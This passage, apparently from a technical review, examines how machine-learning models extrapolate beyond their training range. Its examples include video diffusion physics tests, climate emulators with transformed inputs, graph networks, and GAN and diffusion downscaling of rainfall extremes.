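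For a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million weights had an average speed error of 0.012 inside the training range, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring speeds in the videos. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce it: a smaller model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A larger model, with 456 million weights, did no better outside the range. The failure is striking because a model that just continued the motion it had been shown would be right at any speed.

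To see what the models were doing instead, Kang, Yue and colleagues removed some speeds from the training data. One model was trained only on slow balls (speeds from 1.0 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4.0). Given a ball at an intermediate speed, it tended to speed the ball up or slow it down until the motion resembled the training videos. When the gap was narrower, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. A model can therefore fail even within its training range if the training values are too far apart.

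The collision videos vary mainly in the speeds of the two balls. For these videos, the convex hull was useful for predicting where the models would fail, though it had predicted little for photographs. The models did well on speed combinations that were missing from the training data but inside its hull, and badly on combinations outside the hull.

Another test used only fast balls for training, with speeds from 2.5 to 4.0. Given a slower ball, the model made it move too fast. When the training data also included mirror images, so that balls moved both left and right, a slow ball moving right occasionally reversed and moved left. A regressor that averaged the two directions would tend to stop the ball. The diffusion model instead produced motion that would have been realistic in a training video but was wrong for this ball. Kang, Yue and colleagues call this case-based generalisation, meaning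 the model imitates the most similar training example.

Some features count more than others in determining which training example is most similar. After training on red balls and blue squares, the model turned a red square into a ball as soon as the given frames ended. It favoured colour over shape in all 1,400 tests of this kind. Colour and shape always went together in the training data, as temperature and moisture did in the earlier example of cold, wet days and warm, dry days. But the given frames showed a square, so a model that had learned that objects keep their shape would have kept it square.

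As with the drawings, new combinations were easier than new values. In a more complex simulation, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other types of object, which gives 70 possible sets. Human judges found that 67% of the videos for unseen sets broke the laws of physics when the model had trained on 6 sets, but only 10% when it had trained on 60. The 60-set training data also had ten times as many videos, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of variety and quantity as cleanly as the drawing tests do.

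### Whether large pretrained models do better

Results from small networks trained on toy data may not hold for large ones trained on millions of real images or videos, and Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not carry over to natural images. As a first check, they prompted eight pretrained image generators for red circles with widths between 10% and 90% of the picture. If a model followed the prompts, the measured width would rise by one unit for each unit requested, but the largest rise was 0.076. The best model placed objects correctly 89% of the time but drew the right number only 58% of the time.

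These results show that large pretrained models can still fail to control simple quantities. They aren't evidence about extrapolation, though, because the models' training data almost certainly included both large and small circles.

Large video models have similar problems. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) reports that even the best models often generate physically impossible events. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), these models learn regularities that usually agree with physics, such as the tendency of objects to fall, but nothing forces their videos to obey physical laws.

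A model may nevertheless contain more physical information than its videos show. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, ran real and physically impossible videos backwards through three pretrained video models and recorded the activity inside the networks. A simple linear classifier could then use this activity to tell possible from impossible videos, with an average accuracy of 81% for one model, WAN-1.3B. The classifier did no better than chance on the compressed videos that the network receives as input, so the information must arise inside the network. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of both kinds of video, and recognising an impossible event is different from predicting what happens at a speed the model wasn't trained on.

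Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, provide the defenders' strongest evidence. They adapted six pretrained video models with 5,206 simulated videos of hanging lamps swinging as an earthquake shakes the ceiling. They used only the models' standard generative loss, with no physical equations. The lamps behave like pendulums with lengths between 0.81 and 1.51 metres, and longer pendulums swing more slowly.

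The researchers then tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. For each generated video, they worked out which pendulum length would best explain the motion. For three of the six models, including one called Wan, this length was always outside the training range and on the correct side. For a fourth, it was in at least 33 of 36 tests. Wan's typical error was at most 6.3%, smaller than the 14% to 17% error it would have made by imitating the nearest training length.

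The new lengths are only modestly outside the adaptation range, however. The time a pendulum takes to swing grows with the square root of its length, so the new swings were only about 7% to 8% faster or slower than any in the adaptation videos. It is also hard to tell where a pretrained model's training range ends. These lengths lie outside the adaptation data, but they may fall within the pretraining data, which probably contain swinging objects of many lengths.

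Pretraining may also have helped because the models took the length from the picture rather than from the number Li and colleagues supplied. Changing the number so that the swing should have taken 17% longer or shorter barely changed the length implied by Wan's swing. A picture of a long lamp resembles things a pretrained model has seen before, while a bare number, like the radius in the drawing tests, does not.

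The study also tested two baselines without generative pretraining, a deterministic predictor and a small diffusion-style model trained from scratch. Both had about half of Wan's error on test videos similar to the training data. On the new lengths, however, their outputs landed outside the training range on the correct side in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. The generative baseline had no clear advantage over the deterministic one, so Wan's advantage on the new lengths seems to come from pretraining rather than from generating samples. The study did not include a pretrained deterministic model, which could show whether the pretraining has to be generative.

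Li and colleagues even found that their models worked best when they behaved almost like regressors. The inputs nearly determine the swing, so there is little uncertainty to represent. If the remaining uncertainty has variance *V*, predicting the average gives an expected squared error of *V*, while drawing a random sample gives 2*V*, because the sample varies as much as the true value does. The measurements roughly matched these predictions. With one to three denoising steps, which keep the output close to the average, the squared error was 1.1 to 1.5 times the estimated *V*. With four to forty steps, it was 2.0 to 2.4 times the estimated *V*.

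Random sampling has a clearer purpose for rain than for a lamp on a rod, because the inputs determine much less of the outcome. But a rainfall emulator trained from scratch on a few climate simulations has no broad pretraining, and in that respect it is closer to the two baselines than to Wan.

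## The view that built-in assumptions matter more than the type of model

In the drawing tests, accuracy outside the training range depended far more on the form in which a network received the requested size than on the number of images. Aguilar and colleagues think this holds generally. They argue that extrapolation depends on the form of the inputs, the form of the outputs and the family of functions the model can learn, which together amount to an assumption about how the data arise. In their view, a model extrapolates well only if that assumption is correct. Whether the model returns one answer or draws samples matters less, because either kind can have a right or wrong assumption.

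Rocha and colleagues go further, arguing that a model generalises outside its training data only if it computes with a representation that has the same structure as the process that produced the data.

### Inputs whose range does not shift

Sometimes a change of variables brings new conditions back inside the training range. Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* with networks that replace part of a climate model. The networks use the large-scale temperature and humidity at each height to predict how storms, radiation and turbulence heat and moisten the air at scales too small for the model's grid.

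Moisture is the input that shifts most with warming. Specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air, can reach about 14.5 grams near sea level at 20 °C and 23.5 grams at 28 °C. Air at 28 °C with an ordinary relative humidity of 80% contains 18.8 grams, more than any training example for a network trained on air up to 20 °C.

Beucler and colleagues therefore replaced specific humidity with relative humidity, temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air, and the heat carried by evaporation with a quantity that mostly reflects wind speed. They trained on a simulated ocean-covered planet 4 °C colder than a reference climate and tested on one 4 °C warmer than the reference. The table gives mean squared errors in W²/m⁴.

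| Model | Cold training climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, transformed inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 |

The two networks were indistinguishable in the cold training climate, but in the warm climate the network with the original inputs had five times the error of the one with the new inputs. A network trained in the warm climate had an error of 362 there, so the new inputs removed most of the extra error. Relative humidity accounted for most of the improvement. With the original inputs, longer training in the cold climate made the warm-climate predictions worse.

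The transformations help with warming, but not reliably with other changes. On an equally warm planet with continents, networks trained on the warm ocean planet had an error of 1,354 with the original inputs and 1,241 with the transformed ones, while linear regression had an error of 507.

These tests compare predictions with stored simulations, which is easier than running a network inside a climate model. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering* (2025) ran the harder test with oceans 4 °C warmer. Using relative humidity lowered the error in the heat radiated to space from 4.98 to 3.72 W/m², though some other errors grew.

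Inputs that don't shift can also leave out information the network needs. In the storm example, a network that received only relative humidity could not distinguish a storm at 15 °C from one at 30 °C, so it would predict the same rain for both. The output would need rescaling too, perhaps to rain as a fraction of the moisture the air can hold, which also roughly doubles with every 10 °C.

### Features that make the target simple

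Sine and cosine inputs worked well on the sine curve because they place every new *x* on the same circle as the training data, which turns extrapolation into interpolation. Other useful features simplify the target but leave new cases outside the training range, so the model still has to extrapolate.

Kepler's third law is an example. If *T* is the time a planet takes to orbit its star, *a* its distance from the star and *M* the star's mass, then

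log *T* = 1.5 log *a* − 0.5 log *M* + constant.

Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 planets outside the solar system that orbit within half the Earth–Sun distance of their stars, and tested them on 481 planets that orbit further out.

| Model | Inputs | Error on close planets | Error on distant planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | *a* and *M* | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Network | log *a* and log *M* | 4.4% | 60.9% |
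| Linear regression | log *a* and log *M* | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Logarithms turn the law into a straight line, which linear regression continued with exponents of 1.493 and −0.493. The network fitted the close planets almost equally well, but nothing in its design made it continue the line. Good features therefore aren't enough, because the model also has to use them in the right way.

TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, shows the same difference. Sine and cosine features cut its error on the sine curve from 226% to 0.1%. Logarithms left its error on *x*² at about 85%, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs.

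### An architecture that matches the task

Xu and colleagues built the assumption into the network's design. They studied graph neural networks, which work on points joined by links. At each step, every point collects information from its neighbours through the same small ReLU network.

One task was to find the shortest route from a starting point. A standard algorithm does this by repeating

*d*ₖ(*u*) = min over neighbours *v* of [*d*ₖ₋₁(*v*) + *w*(*v*, *u*)],

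where *d*ₖ(*u*) is the shortest distance to point *u* in at most *k* steps and *w*(*v*, *u*) is the length of the link from *v* to *u*. If one neighbour is 3 from the start with a link of 4, and another is 5 from the start with a link of 1, the answer is the smaller of 7 and 6.

If the design itself takes the minimum over neighbours, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear, and ReLU networks can extrapolate linear functions. The more common design adds up the neighbours' contributions, so the small network would have to approximate the minimum, which it can do only inside the training range. In the experiments, networks with a built-in minimum extrapolated well to graphs with new sizes, structures and link lengths, while networks that summed did not.

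Xu and colleagues proved that the summing design extrapolates badly on the simpler task of finding the largest number of links at any point in a graph. A design with a built-in maximum learns the task if the training graphs are varied enough. Training only on rings does not meet that condition, because every point in a ring has exactly two links.

Changing the inputs can also help a network extrapolate. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network has to learn how the pull between two bodies depends on their masses and distance. Xu and colleagues calculated a term for this pull and supplied it as an input. The term added no new information, since the network already received the masses and positions, but it improved predictions for unfamiliar masses and distances.

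A network's built-in assumptions have to match the target function fairly exactly. A two-layer network whose activation squares its input extrapolated quadratic functions well. A four-layer version did not, because the extra layers produce higher powers.

### Predicting from differences between examples

Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, make each prediction from a training example, called the anchor, and the difference between the anchor and the new case. With *x* as the new input and *x*′ as the anchor, the prediction is

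*f*(*x* − *x*′) · *g*(*x*′),

where *f* and *g* are networks that each return a list of numbers, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results.

In the storm example, the training data stop at 20 °C, but the model can treat a storm at 30 °C as a 20 °C anchor plus a difference of 10 °C. The training data include storms at 20 °C and many pairs of storms 10 °C apart, so only the combination is new. Warming by 10 °C doubles the average rain from any starting point, so the model can learn *f* = 2 for the difference and *g* = 20 mm for the anchor, and their product is the correct 40 mm.

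The largest difference between two training storms is 20 °C, so the method reaches 40 °C at most. In experiments by Netanyahu and colleagues, too, predictions stayed accurate only to about one width of the training range beyond its edge. Their guarantee also requires the true function to break down into a limited number of such products. The method extended repeating patterns well, including one that grew in size, but did much worse on polynomials.

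In one test, a simulated robot had to push an object to goals in a direction it had never trained on. An ordinary network left the object 0.258 from the goal on average. A network that received the anchor and the difference, but wasn't required to multiply two separate parts, left it 0.159 away. The full method, which adds that requirement, left it 0.020 away, so most of the gain came from the multiplication. On an easier reaching task, a plain linear model did as well as the full method.

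Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Known Unknowns* to search for exceptional materials. For each property, they held back the 5% of materials with the highest values and trained on the rest. The held-back values therefore lie outside the training range, though the materials may resemble familiar ones. For example, to predict the stiffness of a compound of boron, rhenium and uranium, the model used a bismuth–holmium–palladium anchor. The step between the anchor and the target compound resembled the step between two training materials, each of which differed from its counterpart in the first pair by one element, replaced with a chemically similar one.

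The next table compares the method with the best of three other methods on some of the properties. Precision is the share of materials picked as top candidates that were in fact top candidates, with a heavy penalty for picking ordinary ones.

| Property | Error, best other method | Error, difference method | Precision, best other method | Precision, difference method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to compression (Materials Project data) | 57.8 | 45.8 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
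| Refractive index | 3.92 | 3.81 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Band gap (AFLOW data) | 1.47 | 1.51 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Thermal conductivity | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Elastic anisotropy | 60.0 | 59.8 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The difference method had the lowest error on ten of the twelve properties of solids, although some of its leads were smaller than the uncertainty. In the plotted examples, the other methods' predictions did not exceed the highest training values.

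Segal and colleagues trained the network only on steps from a lower-valued material to a higher-valued one, so it learned to predict increases. This probably makes the error figures look better than they should, because every material used to calculate them has an exceptionally high value. The precision test is fairer because half its materials are ordinary, and its results are more mixed.

### Training data that separate the causes

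When a physics-based simulation supplies the training data, researchers can also choose what it simulates. Most climate emulators learn from standard scenarios of future emissions, in which greenhouse gases and sulfur pollution tend to rise and fall together. An emulator can fit such data without learning that the gases warm the planet and sulfur cools it.

In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) use an algorithm to design the scenario. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary path of emissions, simulates the temperatures with a simple climate model, trains a small network on the result and measures the network's error on a set of target scenarios. It then calculates how each year's emissions affected that error, adjusts the emissions and repeats.

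With carbon dioxide alone, an emulator trained on one designed scenario had 39–53% less error on six standard scenarios than an emulator trained on those six. With several pollutants, the emulator trained on standard scenarios overestimated the cooling from sulfur, while one trained on a scenario designed for many different targets separated the pollutants' effects well. Womack and colleagues also tested this last emulator on scenarios they had kept out of the design process. When carbon dioxide emissions rose and fell in a bell shape, its smallest improvement over any other emulator was from an *R*² of −0.59 to 0.73.

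The designed scenarios also worked in a more detailed climate model. Two of them, with carbon dioxide only, gave 32.6% less error on a second set of policy scenarios than the six standard ones. No real policy would produce such emissions. One path, for example, swings between −46 and 146 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Error depends heavily on the choice of targets. When the algorithm designed a multi-pollutant scenario for just two idealised experiments, error across all the scenario sets rose by a median of 780%. Womack and colleagues also note that most of their held-out scenarios only combine pollutants in new ways, keeping each one within its training range. Their results are mainly evidence about new combinations, which were also easier than new values in the drawing and video experiments.

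*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) applies a similar idea to the Ai2 Climate Emulator, a learned model of the global atmosphere. Earlier versions behaved unphysically when the oceans were 4 °C warmer than observed, a test also included in *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI climate models. The new version was trained with added simulations in which ocean temperature and carbon dioxide vary independently. It handles both the warmer oceans and a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. It also conserves energy by design, so the new data may not account for all the improvement.

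*AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026), a post on the climate science blog RealClimate, describes a more radical proposal to train emulators on complex, nearly random patterns of ocean temperature that could never occur. Weather usually changes little from one moment to the next, so an emulator trained on real weather learns to predict little change. If the oceans suddenly become warmer, it may leave the air as it was, whereas a physical model would warm it. Training on many sudden changes might teach the emulator to respond to the ocean instead. The proposal rests on unpublished workshop results, so it is too early to say how well it works.

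### How much one has to know in advance

One objection is that all these remedies require knowledge of the answer. Rocha and colleagues argue that all known remedies work because a person has put the right structure into the model. Xu and colleagues write that finding suitable nonlinearities takes expertise or an extensive search. Designing training data also requires knowledge, because the simulator has to be right about conditions nobody has observed.

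The objection is strongest for Kepler's law, where the features practically contain the answer. But the built-in knowledge can be partial. Beucler and colleagues knew that relative humidity changes little as the climate warms, even though they didn't know how storms heat the air. They could check this with humidity data from a warmer simulation, without any of the correct outputs. That check can't guarantee that the relation between inputs and outputs also stays the same, but it requires much less than knowing the relation itself.

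Standardising the colours of each image, an even more general adjustment, was enough for a classifier that Aguilar and colleagues trained to find tumours in tissue images from three hospitals. At a hospital that used different staining, the classifier scored 0.754 without correction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Standardising the colours raised the score to 0.987, slightly above the 0.984 achieved by correcting them with a physical model of how dyes absorb light.

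We often also know that a relationship is monotonic, but this alone constrains extrapolation only weakly. If average rainfall never decreases as temperature rises, storms at 30 °C must bring, on average, at least the 20 mm typical at 20 °C. This rules out reversion to 11 mm but allows 34, 40 or 200 mm. Engression combines monotonicity with pre-additive noise, so Aguilar and colleagues class it as another way of building in an assumption.

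Built-in assumptions can help much less when they are slightly wrong, and incomplete ones can be worse than none. Aguilar and colleagues tested this on an artificial function that repeats in several variables. In one test, the error outside the training range was 0.554 without periodic features, 0.008 with the correct ones and 0.258 when their frequency was wrong by 10%. In another, four variables interacted, and supplying the correct features for only some of them raised the error from 0.353 to between 0.503 and 0.599.

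Ordinary testing may not expose the mistake. The features with the wrong frequency had a slightly lower error inside the training range than the correct ones. Holding back the data nearest the edge for testing works better. In 300 trials with a sine curve, this method picked the right one of four sets of features every time, while cross-validation picked it 81% of the time.

### What generative training adds

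The climate, graph, robot and scenario studies all used models that return a single answer, so their gains outside the training range didn't depend on generative training. Generative training can still help once the right assumption is built in.

In the storm example, suppose that rainfall, including its spread, scales with the moisture the air can hold. A storm that brings 60 mm at 15 °C would bring roughly 170 mm at 30 °C. The table shows what different models might predict at 30 °C after training on storms up to 20 °C.

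| Model | No assumption about warming | Correct assumption built in |
|---|---|---|
| Returns one answer | About 34 mm for every storm, if it extends a straight line | 40 mm for every storm |
| Draws samples | Varied storms, probably with the wrong average | Varied storms that average 40 mm, some of them near 170 mm |

The assumption corrects the average, and sampling restores the variety.

Engression is an exception to this pattern. If the noise is pre-additive, the choice between deterministic and generative training does affect extrapolation, but only because of the assumption about noise.

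## Rainfall extremes: does the GAN extrapolate or only smooth less?

Some of the most direct evidence that generative models cope better with a warmer climate comes from a study of rainfall over New Zealand. *On the Extrapolation of Generative Adversarial Networks for downscaling precipitation extremes* (Rampal, Gibson and colleagues, 2024) compares a deterministic convolutional network with a GAN built on top of it. Both were trained to reproduce the daily rain in a regional climate model, and the paper measures how much of the simulated increase in extreme rain each one captured.

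Extreme rain here means the 99.5th percentile of daily rainfall, the amount exceeded on one day in 200. Averaged over five simulations, it rises by about 5.8% per °C, slightly more slowly than the amount of moisture that air can hold. When the training data included a future climate, the GAN reproduced 97% of this increase and the deterministic network 65%. A GAN trained only on the historical climate reproduced 77%.

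So a GAN that had never seen the warmer climate did better than a deterministic network that had. This may be because the GAN smooths less, rather than because it extrapolates well. The deterministic network missed a third of the increase even with a future climate in its training data, so an unfamiliar climate can't explain that shortfall.

### How the GAN corrects a smooth map

The GAN works in two stages. A deterministic network first turns the coarse weather into a smooth rain map, ŷ_det. A generator then receives this map, the coarse weather and land heights **x**, and random numbers **z**, and produces a map of corrections called residuals. The final map is the sum

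ŷ = ŷ_det + *G*(**x**, ŷ_det, **z**).

The smooth map contains the rain that the coarse weather largely determines, and the residuals add sharp local detail.

Rampal, Ward-Leikis and colleagues (2025), in *An intercomparison of generative machine learning methods for downscaling precipitation*, give the full training loss for this design. With *r* as the true residual and *r̂* as the generated one, the generator minimises

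MSE(*r*, *r̂*) − 0.01 · *D*(*r̂*) + MSE(*y*_max, *ŷ*_max),

where MSE is the mean squared error. *D* is the discriminator's score for how realistic the residuals look, here on an open-ended scale instead of as a probability. The last term, called the intensity constraint, penalises errors in the heaviest rainfall.

In a companion paper, *A Reliable Generative Adversarial Network Approach for Climate Downscaling and Weather Generation*, Rampal, Gibson and colleagues (2024) found that the GAN's skill depended heavily on the weight given to *D*, and that the best weight varied with the season and the measure of skill. Adding the intensity constraint made results reliable over a hundredfold range of weights. A modeller could also add this constraint to a deterministic network, so part of the GAN's advantage may come from a loss that emphasises heavy rain.

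The networks in the 2025 comparison work with ln(rain + 1), so adding a residual in effect multiplies the rain by a factor. Suppose the heaviest days bring 100 mm today and 120 mm in a warmer climate, but the deterministic network's smooth maps show only 65 mm and 78 mm. If the GAN adds a residual that multiplies heavy rain by 1.54, it gives the correct totals in both climates. It then captures the whole 20 mm increase, while the deterministic network captures 13 mm, or 65%.

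In this example, the generator applies the same correction in both climates and has learned nothing about warming. The smooth map already contained the right percentage change, and the GAN only restored the height of the peaks.

### Separating smoothing from the unseen climate

The 2024 study compares two kinds of model and two kinds of training data, and its headline results cover three of the four combinations.

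| Model | Training data include a future climate | Historical training data only |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 65% | *x* |
| GAN | 97% | 77% |

With a future climate in the training data, the GAN is 32 points ahead of the deterministic network, but this gap has nothing to do with extrapolation. The GAN loses 20 points when the future climate is withheld. Whether it extrapolates better than the deterministic network depends on *x*, the number of points the deterministic network loses under the same change.

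The historically trained GAN captured 77/97, or 79%, of what it captured when trained with future data. If the deterministic network also kept 79%, *x* would be about 52%. (If it lost the same 20 points, *x* would be 45%.) Either result would mean that the unseen climate hurt both models about equally and that the GAN's advantage came entirely from smoothing less. A much lower *x* would mean that the GAN extrapolates better than the deterministic network, and a much higher *x* would mean worse.

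Average rainfall offers a partial check on extrapolation, because smoothing mutes individual days but doesn't change the long-term average. The conditional means average out to the overall mean. Both models reproduced the change in annual mean rainfall well even when trained on historical data, although training on future data improved the results. The unseen climate therefore seems to have done limited damage to their predictions of ordinary rain, but it could have done more to their predictions of extremes, which depend on fewer and more unusual days.

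Some of the 77% may not require extrapolation. Warming shifts the climate, but many days late in the century will have temperatures and humidities that also occurred in the past. For example, a future winter day may resemble a past autumn day. A model trained on historical data can handle these days by interpolation.

### Millimetres or per cent

The meaning of the 65% figure depends on whether the increase is measured in millimetres or as a percentage. In the example above, the smooth map rises from 65 mm to 78 mm, which is 65% of the true increase in millimetres but the same 20% rise as in the simulation. Smoothing that reduces every extreme by the same fraction shrinks the increase in millimetres but does not change the percentage increase.

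The study reports its result as a share of the warming-driven increase, which could mean the increase in millimetres or in percent. If it means millimetres, uniform smoothing could account for the deterministic network's entire loss. But if it means percent, the network's extremes rose by about 3.8% per °C instead of 5.8%, and uniform smoothing can't explain that difference.

Smoothing can also reduce the percentage increase in an extreme if it removes a larger share of the rain as the climate warms. Suppose 60 mm of a 100 mm extreme follows from the coarse weather and 40 mm comes from a local burst that the coarse weather doesn't determine. Warming raises the first part to 66 mm and the second to 54 mm, for a total of 120 mm. A smooth map that contained only the first part would show a 10% increase instead of the true 20%. The shortfall would be due to missing local information rather than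 an unfamiliar climate.

In the 2025 comparison, Rampal and colleagues did measure changes in per cent. They trained a U-Net and seven generative models on a single New Zealand simulation covering 1960 to 2096, then tested them on four simulations driven by other global models, 560 years in all. The next table gives results for the wettest day of the year. A bias of −6 means the model's percentage increase was six percentage points too small on average.

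| Model | Error in late-century amount (mm) | Bias in percentage change, new simulations | Bias in percentage change, training simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net (deterministic) | 25.5 | −6.0 | −16.6 |
| Earlier GAN | 9.9 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Later GAN | 9.3 | −6.9 | −12.7 |
| Diffusion with residuals | 6.5 | −5.3 | −11.4 |
| Flow matching, Gaussian noise | 21.5 | −6.8 | −10.1 |
| Flow matching, heavy-tailed noise | 6.4 | −1.7 | −5.1 |
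| Flow matching with residuals, heavy-tailed noise | 8.1 | −6.8 | −14.2 |

The later GAN cut the U-Net's error in millimetres by almost two thirds, but its percentage change was no better. Most of the diffusion and flow matching models also made the extremes about the right size but did not make them grow fast enough. A comparison in millimetres alone would have made these models seem to capture much more of the warming signal.

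The last column shows that all the models in the table except the earlier GAN clearly underestimated the change even in the simulation they had trained on. They had failed to learn something in their training data, so this failure does not require an unseen climate. The shortfall was larger in the training simulation than in the new ones, perhaps because the true change was larger too.

Rampal and colleagues point out that the models learn from one day at a time, while the climate signal emerges over decades. A day's rain depends far more on that day's weather than on how much the planet has warmed, and there are few extreme days from which to learn the effect of warming. A model can therefore score very well in training while missing much of the trend in extremes.

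### What the two best models have in common

Only the earlier GAN and the flow matching model with heavy-tailed noise reproduced the changes reliably. But the earlier GAN was by far the worst of the generative models at representing uncertainty. Its samples for the same day were so similar that Rampal and colleagues call them nearly deterministic. In one case study of a former tropical cyclone with spiral bands of rain, neither GAN reproduced the storm's structure, while the diffusion and flow matching models broadly did.

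This makes it unlikely that the earlier GAN succeeded by learning the full range of possible outcomes, as engression is supposed to do. It may instead have succeeded because its training favoured sharp maps with the right peaks. Rampal and colleagues suggest that the intensity constraint and a squared-error term applied to individual samples, rather than to their average, helped. But the later GAN also had an intensity constraint and still missed much of the change.

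The flow matching model starts from heavy-tailed noise, random numbers that include large values more often than a bell curve would, which may suit rainfall. Its samples were well calibrated, meaning that the simulated rainfall landed in each part of their range about as often as it should. So a model can have a realistic spread and also capture the change. But a version that used the same noise to predict residuals captured the change no better than the U-Net did. Rampal and colleagues describe their explanations as largely speculative and say that success on this measure may partly be due to chance.

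Further work supports the GAN's usefulness but doesn't show whether it extrapolates or only smooths less. In *Downscaling with AI reveals the large role of internal variability*, Rampal, Gibson and colleagues (2025) trained the GAN on a simulation driven by one global model and then applied it to others. Averaged over New Zealand's land area, the changes it predicted in mean and extreme rainfall agreed well with regional simulations driven by two global models it had not been trained on. This shows that the GAN can transfer between global models, which is a different problem from extrapolating to more warming.

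### A stronger deterministic baseline

The U-Net in the New Zealand comparison minimised squared error, so it is the kind of weak baseline that Legasa and colleagues warn about. The logarithmic scale can weaken it further. In the earlier example with 50 mm of rain one time in five, the average is 10 mm, but the average of ln(rain + 1) is 0.79, which converts back to only 1.2 mm. A network that minimises squared error on this scale therefore predicts much less than the true average, which may help explain why the U-Net was too dry in its seasonal averages as well as its extremes.

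Legasa and colleagues instead used a deterministic emulator whose loss penalises underestimates of heavy rain more strongly. They compared it with three probabilistic models in the test over France described earlier. Because the test climate was mostly within the training range, the results mainly concern smoothing and how the models represent uncertainty.

The deterministic emulator did fairly well on the 99th percentile of wet-day rainfall, underestimating it by more than 13% at only about one location in twenty. The two diffusion models did even better and reproduced the overall distribution of rainfall very closely. Their regional average rainfall was at most about 1 mm too low, even in the far upper tail. They also produced realistic fine detail, which the deterministic emulator lacked. A suitable loss can therefore remove only part of the smoothing.

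The fourth model generated samples in a simpler way. For each grid cell, it predicted the chance of rain and the shape of the distribution of rainfall amounts, using the same network as the deterministic emulator except for the final layer. At individual grid cells, its range of outcomes was the most realistic of all the models. But it drew each cell independently, so its maps showed scattered wet and dry spots. The diffusion models' main advantage over it was that they produced spatially coherent storms.

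Legasa and colleagues then selected eight days, five of them because they were extreme in some way, and drew 1,000 samples per day from each probabilistic model. One was the day with the highest rainfall in any grid cell. They averaged each cell with its neighbours, and the deterministic emulator's largest error on that day was still 148.7 mm. The highest samples from the two diffusion models fell short by 54.9 mm and 50.6 mm at each model's worst location. No model's samples consistently covered the most extreme events.

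This comparison gives the diffusion models an advantage because it sets a single deterministic prediction against the closest of 1,000 samples. CRPS is fairer because it scores all the samples, and by that measure the diffusion models also beat the deterministic emulator on all eight days. The difference was clearest on the most extreme days.

In another respect the test is harsh, because the researchers chose the day for its exceptional rain. The test period has about 35,000 days, so all 1,000 samples from even a perfect model would fall short of the simulated rain on about 35 days at any given location. A search for the wettest grid cell is likely to find one of those days. Missing such an event doesn't by itself prove that a model is wrong, although a gap of 50 mm after averaging over neighbouring cells is large.

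The results don't contradict the New Zealand findings, but they limit how those findings can be interpreted. A generative model can improve on a deterministic emulator designed for heavy rain, so its advantage doesn't come only from comparison with weak baselines. Its problems with the most extreme rain also begin inside the training range, before it has to extrapolate.

### Moving to a different region

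Another way to test an emulator under unfamiliar conditions is to apply it to a new place. In *RainShift*, Harder, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) compared a deterministic network, a GAN and a diffusion model for downscaling rainfall. They trained the models on up to twelve regions, mainly in the Global North, and tested them on six others, including the Amazon Basin, West Africa and the Tibetan Plateau. The inputs came from a global reconstruction of past weather, and the target rainfall came from satellites.

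The GAN and the diffusion model scored better than the deterministic network in almost every region, and with the largest training set the two generative models did about equally well. But the scores were measured by CRPS, which favors forecasts that express uncertainty, so a generative model can score better in an unfamiliar region because it smooths less there, as it does in the regions it was trained on.

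A better test of transfer is how much skill each model loses when the target region is missing from its training data. Losses reached 37% and depended more on the region than on the type of model. The diffusion model usually did best when trained on the target region. The GAN's results varied more. In the Amazon Basin and at Cape Horn, it did at least as well when trained on many other regions as when trained on the target region. The deterministic network's results were also mixed, so the generative models had no consistent advantage in retaining skill.

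After training only on western North America, the deterministic network became numerically unstable on the much drier Tibetan Plateau, while the generative models remained stable. Harder and colleagues fixed the problem with quantile mapping, which replaces each input rainfall value in the new region with the value of the same rank in the training region. This brought the inputs back into the training range and improved the results in nearly all regions.

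Quantile mapping resembles the use of relative humidity in climate models, since both make new inputs look like the old ones. But if heavy rain in the coarse inputs becomes more intense as the climate warms, quantile mapping reduces it to historical intensities, and the predicted increase disappears unless the modeller restores it afterwards.

Moving to another region also changes more than a few degrees of warming would. Mountains, coastlines and the main causes of rain all differ at once, so a model that fails in the Amazon after training in Europe might still handle a warmer Europe. *RainShift* gives good evidence that generative training doesn't remove the effects of an unfamiliar setting, but it doesn't measure how models respond to warming.

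### What training on a future climate adds

The most reliable remedy so far is to train on data from a warmer future climate. Emulators of regional climate models can do this because a physics-based model has already simulated that climate. This isn't possible for models trained on weather observations, which are widely used for local projections.

*CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a much larger scale. Thirteen institutions contributed 40 model configurations for the European Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. Each group trained its models on 1961–1980 alone, and also on those years combined with 2080–2099 under high emissions. The organisers then tested them on 2041–2060. Models trained only on 1961–1980 had to extrapolate to a warmer climate, while for the others the test period fell between the two training periods. The groups received the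 test inputs but not the correct outputs, so they couldn't tune their models to them.

The models trained only on history systematically underestimated future changes, and those trained with future data did considerably better. For rainfall, generative models were consistently better than deterministic ones, even though several of the deterministic models used losses designed for rain rather than plain squared error. The generative advantage was smaller for daily maximum temperature, which the coarse weather determines much more closely. This is what we would expect if generative training mainly corrects smoothing.

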